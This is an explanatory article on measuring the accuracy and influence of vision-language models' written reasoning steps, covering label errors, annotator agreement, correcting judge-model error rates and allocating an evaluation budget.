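The gap between the two scores doesn't show lying either, because noticing that two pictures differ is much easier than saying how. The procedure also encourages the model to invent differences. If it answers "four", it is then told that there are four differences and asked to find them. If it detects only three, it has to contradict the prompt or make one up.

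Another of the benchmark's tests does bear on what influences the answer. Lv and colleagues asked the same model whether two pictures were the same and, separately, whether they were different. GPT-4o contradicted itself on 5.0% of the easy pairs and 22.8% of the hard ones. A model that says yes to both questions can't have based both answers on a comparison of the pictures. At least one answer was probably based on the wording of the question.

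### Evidence that a model lists and then ignores

Sometimes the response shows that the written steps didn't influence the answer. A model asked for the colour of "the car" in a photograph of several cars may correctly list all the cars and their colours, then name a single colour as if there were only one car. Dai, Huang and colleagues (2026) call this a process failure in *Seeing Is Not Enough*, because the model has the relevant evidence but the evidence doesn't constrain its decision. This differs from a perceptual failure, in which the model never had the evidence.

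Five models received 457 ambiguous questions of this kind about everyday photographs. The right response is to list the possibilities or ask which object the user means. The table shows how often the models gave a single answer instead.

| Model | No instructions | Told to list candidates first | Candidates marked in the image | Marked, with a procedure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 98.5% | 54.7% | 98.9% | 9.2% |
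| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 95.8% | 48.9% | 90.2% | 8.5% |
| GLM-4.6V | 99.0% | 62.0% | 95.0% | 12.0% |
| Mistral-Small-3.2 | 100.0% | 85.0% | 100.0% | 9.0% |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 97.0% | 10.0% | 24.0% | 11.0% |

In the last column, the models had to inspect the candidates, judge whether only one fitted the question, then decide how to respond. The marks were the same as in the previous column, so the improvement came from the procedure rather than a clearer view. The models still answered at least 99% of the unambiguous questions correctly, so they had not simply learned to ask for clarification every time.

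The paper's abstract reports that models which correctly list the candidates still commit to one answer more than 95% of the time. The table supports that figure only for models given no instructions. Among models told to list the candidates first, the rate was 10% to 85%. Committing to one answer also may not always be a failure, since someone who asks about "the car" may mean the large one in front. Telling models to list the candidates first may have worked partly by indicating what kind of response the researchers wanted.

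In a second experiment, the models had to identify the stage of an activity, such as whether an intended change was still in progress or complete. On photographs of physical changes, three of the models averaged 29.4% without guidance and 86.1% when the prompt named the two stages and described how to tell them apart. With a description of the wrong pair of stages, they scored 26.7%. The right instructions clearly matter, but this is weaker evidence that the models had already seen what they needed, because naming two stages makes guessing easier and describing the difference may lead a model to look at a detail it had missed.

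In the car example, "The car is red" doesn't follow from a list of a red, a blue and a white car, so an annotator labeling steps can mark it as an incorrect inference. A team can also check for such errors automatically by removing the final answer from a trajectory and asking a second model to answer from the steps alone. If the second model gets a different answer, the steps probably don't support the original one. If it gets the same answer, the steps are sufficient, but the first model may still have settled on the answer before writing them.

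### Do accurate visual claims predict a right answer?

In *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive*, Nyandwi, Mathur and colleagues (2026) analyzed 7,000 responses from seven small open vision-language models to visual puzzles and to questions from MathVista and MMMU. When a response's claims about the image were accurate, the answer was right 87.8% of the time, compared with 26.9% otherwise. The gap probably wouldn't be so large if the written perception steps had nothing to do with the answer. Merely mentioning something in the image didn't help, since 52.6% of the responses that did so were right, against 55.9% of those that didn't. A measure that rewards models for referring to the image would therefore not capture whether their claims about it are accurate, which is what was associated with right answers.

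The 61-point gap is probably an overestimate. GPT-4o labelled the responses using the question, the correct answer and the model's output. The paper doesn't list the image as an input. Without the image, GPT-4o would have to guess whether a claim such as "bar A reaches 45" is true, and a wrong final answer would make the claim look false. The paper's checks of GPT-4o's labels against people and other models used text-only problems, so they don't show how accurately it labels claims about images.

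Even a reliable gap would only show an association. A blurred chart can cause both a false written reading and a wrong answer, even if the model never used that reading. Nyandwi and colleagues make the same general point about their measure and caution that written reasoning may be incomplete or composed after the model has settled on an answer.

Their counts give another estimate of how many right answers come with false visual claims. About 1,070 of the roughly 3,730 right answers, or 29%, had no "accurate" label. That matches the share Kanade and Ganu found by hand for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, perhaps by coincidence. But 1,421 responses mentioned nothing specific in the image, and it isn't clear how the judge labelled their visual claims. If it marked them all as not accurate, only about 7% of right answers would have a false claim.

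### When the evaluator sees only a summary

Outside evaluators can't read the full reasoning of many commercial models. According to OpenAI's 2025 developer documentation, its interface doesn't return the raw reasoning of its reasoning models, though users can request a summary. The thinking text from Anthropic's Claude 4 models is also a summary, according to Anthropic's documentation, and Google's documentation lists "thought summaries" for Gemini. The text returned varies by model, so a team should check the documentation for the exact version it tests and record what kind of text it received. Open models such as Qwen3-VL return everything they write when a team runs them on its own machines.

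Hidden reasoning can make up most of a model's output. In *Humanity's Sixth Sense*, for example, GPT-6 Astra used far more tokens to think than to answer.

A step score for a summary is a score for the summary. Suppose a model's full reasoning has 20 perception steps, two of them false, and the summary keeps five at random. The chance that it contains neither false step is

(15/20) × (14/19) ≈ 0.55,

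so more than half of such summaries would look flawless. Real summaries aren't random samples. They may leave out a misreading that the model later corrected, or state a reading more confidently than the original did. They can also add errors of their own. It would therefore be unfair to rank a model with summarized reasoning against one whose full reasoning is available.

Asking every model to write out its steps in the visible answer, and scoring only those steps, makes the comparison fairer. See2Think takes roughly this approach, which works without access to a model's internals. But a model that reasons in private first may have its answer before it writes the first visible step, in which case the score only measures how well it explains that answer.

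Evaluators also can't edit reasoning that the interface doesn't return, for example by replacing 45 with 40. They can still change the chart, corrupt a returned picture or add a hint to the prompt, because these tests need only the input and the answer.

### Why false steps matter even without influence

One reply to the objection is that many people use the explanation itself. If a model misreads a bar in a chart as 45, someone who copies that value gets a wrong number whether or not the misreading affected the model's answer. Similarly, a student may learn from a worked solution, and an inspector may decide where to look because a model reported a crack in a particular weld. These readers need the steps to be true, and labels based on the image measure that directly.

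The reply is convincing within its scope, but it doesn't cover readers who use the steps to predict what the model will do next. The model that copied 15 from the chart's title wrote three true steps, so a reader would reasonably conclude that it can read bars. On a chart without that title, it might get the answer wrong. Anyone who wants to rely on a model for new images because its reasoning looks sound also needs to know whether the steps influence the answer. Finding out requires changing a step, or the evidence for it, and seeing what happens to the answer.

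## Allowing for label errors and dividing a budget

All of these tests rely on step labels, some of which will be wrong. A label error is a step label that differs from the one careful expert adjudication would give. A team can write labeling rules that prevent many of these errors, measure how common the rest are, and allow for them in the results.

### Where label errors come from

Annotators may disagree about a step's type before they even check whether it is true. In the tests of judges by Uppaal and colleagues, one annotator counted an average of 3.2 perception steps per response and the other 3.4, although the responses were already divided into sentences. A sentence such as "Bar A is the taller one" could be a reading of the chart or a conclusion from two earlier readings. It helps to settle where each step begins and ends, and what type it is, before anyone judges whether it is true.

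Some images are ambiguous. If the top of a bar lies between the gridlines for 40 and 45, one annotator may accept 43 while another insists on 42. A tolerance written down in advance settles most such cases, and a "can't tell" label is better than a forced guess for the rest.

Partly true steps are harder to score. A model may write that a man in a red jacket is holding a dog's lead when he is holding the lead but his jacket is orange. Cheng, Dai and Sun (2026), in *Constraint-Anchored Reasoning Traces*, gave their annotators a "partially correct" option for such steps and then counted them all as incorrect. That rule is reasonable, but counting them as correct would give a lower error rate for the same responses.

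The share of claims judged unsupported can vary several-fold depending on how strictly a judge treats borderline claims. In *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search*, Samieyan Sahneh and Aiello (2025) had three judges check nearly 12,000 claims by Gemini 2.5 Pro against the transcripts and descriptions of the videos it cited. The share judged unsupported ranged from 3.7% to 18.7%, depending on the judge. GPT-5.2 was the strictest, and in one comparison with a human annotator it flagged 12 claims that the annotator considered supported. Samieyan Sahneh and Aiello attribute this to GPT-5.2's stricter view of what counts as overstated.

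### Errors inherited from an earlier step

When a valid subtraction uses a misread value, as in "45 − 25 = 20" for the bar chart, either label is defensible, so annotators need a rule. A workable one is:

- Judge a perception step only against the image.
- Judge an inference step only by whether it follows from the steps it uses.
- If an inference step uses a false step, label it correct and record which error it inherits.
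- If a step merely repeats an earlier misreading, don't count a new error. If the model claims to have looked again and gives the same wrong value, do.

Under this rule, "45 − 25 = 20" inherits the misreading, but "45 − 25 = 30" would be a second error.

Cheng and colleagues use a different rule. Their annotators matched each step to the closest step in a reference solution and marked it incorrect if its main claim differed. Their main finding is that in 65% of cases, every step after a model's first error was also wrong. By this standard, 20 is wrong because the reference has 15, so the 65% includes valid reasoning from a single misreading as well as new mistakes. This figure measures how far errors spread, but a team that wants to count a model's separate mistakes needs the other rule.

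### Measuring agreement

The usual way to estimate how reliable labels are is to have two people label the same steps independently. Suppose they label 100 steps:

| | Second annotator: correct | Second annotator: incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| First annotator: correct | 80 | 6 |
| First annotator: incorrect | 6 | 8 |

Percentage agreement is the share of steps with the same label, here 88%. That sounds high, but each annotator marked 86% of the steps correct, so they would often have agreed even if they had handed out their labels at random. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

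kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Chance agreement is 0.86 × 0.86 + 0.14 × 0.14 = 0.76, so kappa is (0.88 − 0.76)/(1 − 0.76) = 0.50. If each annotator had marked half the steps incorrect, chance agreement would be 0.50, and the same 88% agreement would give a kappa of 0.76.

When the aim is to find false steps, how often annotators agree on those steps is also worth reporting. When one annotator in the table marked a step incorrect, the other did too in 8 of 14 cases, or 57%. This rate, called positive specific agreement, is easier to interpret than kappa.

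Kappa is for categories. For numbers, such as how many false steps each response contains, researchers use an intraclass correlation. In its basic form this is

variance between responses / (variance between responses + variance from rating error).

If the true number of false steps per response has a variance of 1 and rating errors add a variance of 0.5, the correlation between two independent ratings of the same responses is 1/1.5 = 0.67. This correlation measures agreement on the total for each response, not on the labels of single steps.

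### Why published agreement figures aren't interchangeable

Cheng and colleagues report a kappa of 0.81 for agreement on whether a step is correct, which is high for this kind of work. Two text-only studies also report agreement between annotators. Liu (2026), in *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering*, had two clinical students sort wrong answers to medical questions by type of failure. Langner, Eliasz and colleagues (2025), in *Divide, Cache, Conquer*, had two people mark which emotions a text might evoke.

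| Source | What the raters labelled | Measure | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues | Whether a step is correct | Kappa | 0.81 |
| Cheng and colleagues | Whether a correction targeted the first wrong step | Kappa | 0.76 |
| Liu | Which of three types a failure belongs to | Kappa | 0.61 |
| Barrios and Jin | Whether two steps match (program and person) | Kappa | 0.53 |
| Uppaal and colleagues | Number of unfaithful steps (judge and people) | Intraclass correlation | 0.69 |
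| Samieyan Sahneh and Aiello | Whether a video supports a claim | Percentage | 87.8% |
| Langner and colleagues | Which emotions a text evokes | Positive specific agreement | 0.79 |

The figures in the last column are not comparable enough to rank these studies. The annotators behind the 0.81 had a reference step beside each model step, so they could often compare two sentences instead of interpreting the image unaided. Merging "partially correct" with "incorrect" also removed a distinction they could have disagreed about. Cohen's kappa compares two annotators and this study had three, so the figure is presumably an average over pairs. A team whose annotators have only the image should expect lower agreement.

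Agreement also depends on the mix of cases. Barrios and Jin deliberately included many borderline pairs. The 87.8% agreement comes from 49 claims. If about half of them were unsupported, it corresponds to a kappa of about 0.76, whereas nearly the same percentage gave a kappa of 0.50 in the worked example. Liu's annotators agreed 94% of the time on one type of failure and disagreed mainly over whether an error was one of fact or of reasoning. Annotators are likely to have similar disputes over the border between perception and inference.

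High agreement doesn't show that labels are right. In the study by Langner and colleagues, positive specific agreement was 0.93 between repeated runs of DeepSeek-V3 and 0.79 between the two people. Running a judge twice measures its consistency, so a misreading that it repeats every time counts as agreement.

### How errors build up over a trajectory

Label errors that seem tolerable for single steps become serious when a score depends on the whole trajectory. If a judge wrongly flags a share a of sound steps, and its mistakes are independent, the chance that it flags a flawless trajectory of K steps at least once is

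1 − (1 − a)^K.

With a = 5%, a judge would flag 1 − 0.95⁹ = 37% of flawless nine-step trajectories. That error rate is realistic for a good automatic checker. Cheng and colleagues estimate that theirs wrongly rejected about 5% of true statements about everyday photographs and 9% about film scenes. At 9%, the judge would flag 57% of the flawless trajectories.

This makes "all steps correct" a harsh and uneven score. The table applies the 5% to the average response lengths Barrios and Jin report for three models, assuming every step is correct.

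| Model | Average steps | Flawless trajectories flagged at least once |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Instant | 4.6 | 21% |
| GPT-5-mini | 7.6 | 32% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 17.1 | 58% |

If all three reasoned perfectly, GPT-5.2 Instant would score 79% and Gemini 2.5 Flash 42%, purely because Gemini writes more.

Missed errors raise the score, but usually by less than false alarms lower it. Suppose 60% of a model's nine-step trajectories are flawless and the rest contain one false step each, which the judge catches 80% of the time. The judge passes 63% of the flawless trajectories and 13% of the others, so the model scores 43% instead of 60%.

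Assuming independence probably overstates the problem somewhat. If a judge's false alarms all fell in the same few trajectories, as they might with a handful of blurred images, it could flag as few as 5% of flawless trajectories. But for the checker that Cheng and colleagues used, the correlation between consecutive results was at most about 0.08, so independence was a fair approximation.

An error rate per step doesn't build up in this way, but a wordy model can lower its rate by stating obvious facts. The comparison is fairest when every model gets the same number of checks. For each value that a question requires, annotators record whether the model read it correctly, misread it or left it out. This works best when most solutions need the same values.

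### Correcting a measured rate

If a team knows how often its judge makes each kind of mistake, it can correct the overall rate. Sensitivity is the share of false steps that the judge flags, and specificity is the share of sound steps that it accepts. The judge's flags consist of the false steps it catches and the sound steps it wrongly flags, so

observed = sensitivity × true + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true).

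Solving for the true rate gives

true = (observed + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

Epidemiologists have used this formula since 1978 to estimate how common a disease is when the test for it is imperfect. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to judge models.

Suppose a judge with a sensitivity of 0.8 and a specificity of 0.9 flags 30% of one model's perception steps and 15% of another's. The corrected rates are 0.20/0.70 = 29% and 0.05/0.70 = 7%. The first model therefore misreads images four times as often as the second, rather than twice as often as in the raw figures. The correction is larger for the better model because more of its steps are sound and can be wrongly flagged. False alarms and misses would cancel out if one in three steps were actually wrong.

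With this judge, an observed rate below 10% would give a negative corrected rate. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a study of reviews of scientific papers, sets negative rates to zero. The model may still have made errors in such cases, because the estimated specificity may be too low for these images.

### When the correction fails

*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) notes that the formula assumes a judge better than random guessing, which here means it flags false steps more often than sound ones. A judge only slightly better than that is still nearly useless. If its sensitivity and specificity are both 0.6, the formula's denominator is 0.2, so an error of 2 percentage points in the observed rate becomes an error of 10 points in the corrected one.

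It is more dangerous when the judge's error rates differ between models. Suppose two models each misread the image in 15% of their steps. The judge catches 80% of the first model's misreadings but only 50% of the second's, because it tends to misread images in the same way as the second model. With a specificity of 0.9 for both, it flags 20.5% of the first model's steps and 16% of the second's. If the team corrects both results using the judge's error rates on the first model, it estimates misreading rates of 15% and 9%, which makes the second model seem much more accurate than it is.

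*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a worse case on text-only biology questions from the benchmark MMLU-Pro. Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B but appeared 12.7 points less accurate when Mistral Large judged the answers. Correcting both scores with the same sensitivity and specificity widened the false gap to 33.0 points, with a 95% interval of 19 to 49. Mistral Large was barely better than guessing on Gemma's answers, where sensitivity plus specificity minus 1 was 0.09, compared with 0.38 on Qwen's.

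Estimating the judge's errors separately for each model removed the confident wrong answer, but the interval then ran from 64 points behind to 53 points ahead. Checking whether the judge performs equally well on both models isn't a complete safeguard either. On mathematics questions, Fiedler found no clear difference in the judge's performance between the two models, which were within 0.3 points of each other. The shared correction still put Gemma 8.9 points behind, with an interval that excluded zero.

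The choice of steps for expert labelling can also distort the correction. If a team sends experts equal numbers of flagged and accepted steps so that they see enough errors, it will misestimate the judge's sensitivity and specificity unless it weights each step by the number of steps it represents. Suppose the true error rate is 15% and the judge has a sensitivity of 0.8 and a specificity of 0.9. Without weighting, a sample of 100 flagged and 100 accepted steps would make its sensitivity appear to be 0.94 and its specificity 0.70.

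Lee and colleagues show that the formula remains valid if the expert-labelled steps contain more or fewer errors than the full set, as long as the judge is as accurate on false steps in one set as in the other, and likewise on sound steps. This condition is likely to fail when the expert labels come from clean charts and the full set contains photographs.

### Dividing a fixed budget

Suppose a team has $2,000 to compare how often two models misread images. It has 500 questions, each with its own image, and each response contains five perception steps, so the two models produce 5,000 steps in total. The judge costs 20 cents per response. An expert label costs $1, based on two minutes of work at $30 an hour. VisualProcessBench's annotators took 42 seconds per step by comparison.

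| Expense | Amount | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Judge labels for every perception step | 1,000 responses | $200 |
| Expert labels for a random subsample | 1,500 steps | $1,500 |
| Second expert label for part of the subsample | 250 steps | $250 |
| Settling disagreements | About 25 steps | $50 |

The team draws 150 images at random, and experts label every perception step in both models' responses to those images, which gives 750 expert labels per model. The second expert should work without seeing the first expert's labels or the judge's. Langner and colleagues found that labelling from scratch took about 50% longer than checking pre-filled labels, so the price has to allow for the extra time.

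Steps about the same image tend to be right or wrong together, because a blurred chart makes all its bars hard to read. An interval that treats them as independent will be too narrow. If m is the number of labelled steps per image for one model and ρ is the correlation between them, the variance grows by a factor of

1 + (m − 1)ρ.

With m = 5 and ρ = 0.2, the factor is 1.8, and the 750 labels carry as much information as 417 independent ones. If the true error rate is 15%, the 95% interval from the expert labels is ±3.4 percentage points instead of ±2.6.

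There are two ways to add the judge's labels. The team can put the judge's rate for all 2,500 steps through the correction formula, using the expert labels to estimate sensitivity and specificity. Or it can start from the experts' rate and adjust it:

estimate = expert rate + λ × (judge's rate on all steps − judge's rate on the expert-labelled steps).

The weight λ depends on how closely the judge's labels follow the experts', and is about 0.55 here. Suppose the experts mark 17% of the steps they check as false, while the judge flags 22% of those steps but only 20% of all steps. The sample was apparently a little harder than average, so the estimate falls to 17 + 0.55 × (20 − 22) = 15.9%. This method is a form of prediction-powered inference.

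The table compares the precision of the methods for one model and a judge with a sensitivity of 0.8 and a specificity of 0.9.

| Method | 95% interval |
|---|---|
| Expert labels alone | ±3.4 points |
| Judge's rate with the correction formula | ±4.1 points |
| Expert rate adjusted with the judge's labels | ±2.9 points |

With this judge, the correction formula does worse than ignoring the judge, because it adds the uncertainty about the judge's errors and then divides by 0.7. Lee and colleagues find that a corrected judge can beat human labels alone only if it is accurate enough. When sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must be at least 85% even under the best conditions. None of the seven judges they tested was accurate enough on Chatbot Arena, where people vote between two models' responses, but GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on an easier benchmark. The formula is more useful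 when the expert labels come from an earlier project and aren't a random sample of the current steps.

Adjusting the expert rate is the better choice here. If the team had spent the judge's $200 on more expert labels instead, the interval would have been ±3.2 points, so the judge is only slightly better value. Fiedler also found this kind of estimate the most reliable of those compared, although it gave Gemma a lead of 14.9 points in biology instead of 4.8. The interval for the difference between the two models is roughly ±4 points, so the team shouldn't claim to have found a smaller gap than that.

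A bootstrap can calculate these intervals without a value for ρ. A program draws 150 images with replacement from those the experts labelled and 350 from the others, keeping each image's steps and both models' responses together. It does this 10,000 times, recalculates the estimate each time, and takes the middle 95% of the results as the interval. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* resamples whole papers in the same way, and also redraws the sensitivity and specificity each time. The bootstrap suits this design because the expert-labelled steps are part of the full set, whereas the standard result for the correction formula in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) assumes that the two samples are independent.

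Published sample sizes are a poor guide to how many expert labels a team needs. In one example from Lee and colleagues, about 200 expert labels keep the interval under 10 points wide, but the corrected score is exactly zero, so the lower half of the interval is cut off. Their intervals for real models on Chatbot Arena were 18 to 27 points wide.

### More images or more labels per image

For a given number of labels, more images give a more precise estimate. If the experts labelled two steps per response for 375 images, instead of five for 150, the interval from their labels alone would shrink from ±3.4 to ±2.8 points. But they would have to study 225 more images. If studying an image takes c times as long as judging one step, the most efficient number of steps per image is about

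√( c × (1 − ρ)/ρ ).

With c = 4 and ρ = 0.2, this is 4 steps per image. The best number is lower for simple charts, which take little time to study, and higher for pathology slides.

Labelling the same step several times reduces expert error but covers fewer steps for the same money. Suppose each expert mislabels 5% of steps at random, in both directions. If the true error rate is 15%, single labels would give an estimate of 18.5%. A majority vote of three experts would give 15.5%, but the same money would cover only a third as many steps, and the interval would widen from ±3.4 to ±5.9 points.

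Labelling part of the sample twice is a cheaper way to deal with this. Two experts who each make 5% errors independently will disagree on 2 × 0.05 × 0.95 = 9.5% of steps, or about 24 of the 250 labelled twice. The team can estimate the error rate from the disagreement, then apply the correction formula to the experts' labels: (0.185 + 0.95 − 1)/(0.95 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.15. With so few double-labelled steps, the expert error rate could be from about 3% to 7%, which adds some uncertainty. This method also misses mistakes that both experts make.

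If the team only wants to rank the models, it can spend more on new images, because random expert errors affect both models in much the same way. But it needs the second labels if it wants to publish an error rate that people will rely on.

### What to report

Fiedler gives a checklist for evaluations that use judges, most of which carries over to step labels. A report on scored trajectories should state:

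- how the team divided responses into steps, and how it labelled partly true steps and inherited errors
- whether it scored full reasoning, a summary or steps in the visible answer
- the exact versions of the models and the judge, with the judge's prompt
- the number of images, responses and steps for each model, including any that the team dropped
- both the raw and the corrected error rates, with the method of correction
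- the judge's sensitivity and specificity for each model, with intervals
- how the team chose the steps for expert labelling, and the full table of agreement between experts
- what the intervals cover, and whether they treat steps from one image as related.

The full agreement table takes little space and lets readers calculate any measure they prefer. If the judge is poor, or much better on one model than another, Fiedler advises making a weaker claim rather than choosing the estimate that looks best.

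### When answer-only scoring is enough

Many evaluations don't need step labels. If an open-ended question asks for a single reading, such as the height of bar A, the answer is the perception step, so scoring the answer already checks that step. Step labels also add little when people will use only the answer and can check it easily, as when a model reads a serial number that they can look up in a database. A developer who wants a quick warning that a new version has become worse can start with the answer score and label steps only if that score drops.

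For other tasks, a team can read a random sample of responses with correct answers before deciding. If it reads 80 and finds no false steps, probably fewer than 4% of such responses contain one, and the $2,000 would be better spent on more test questions.
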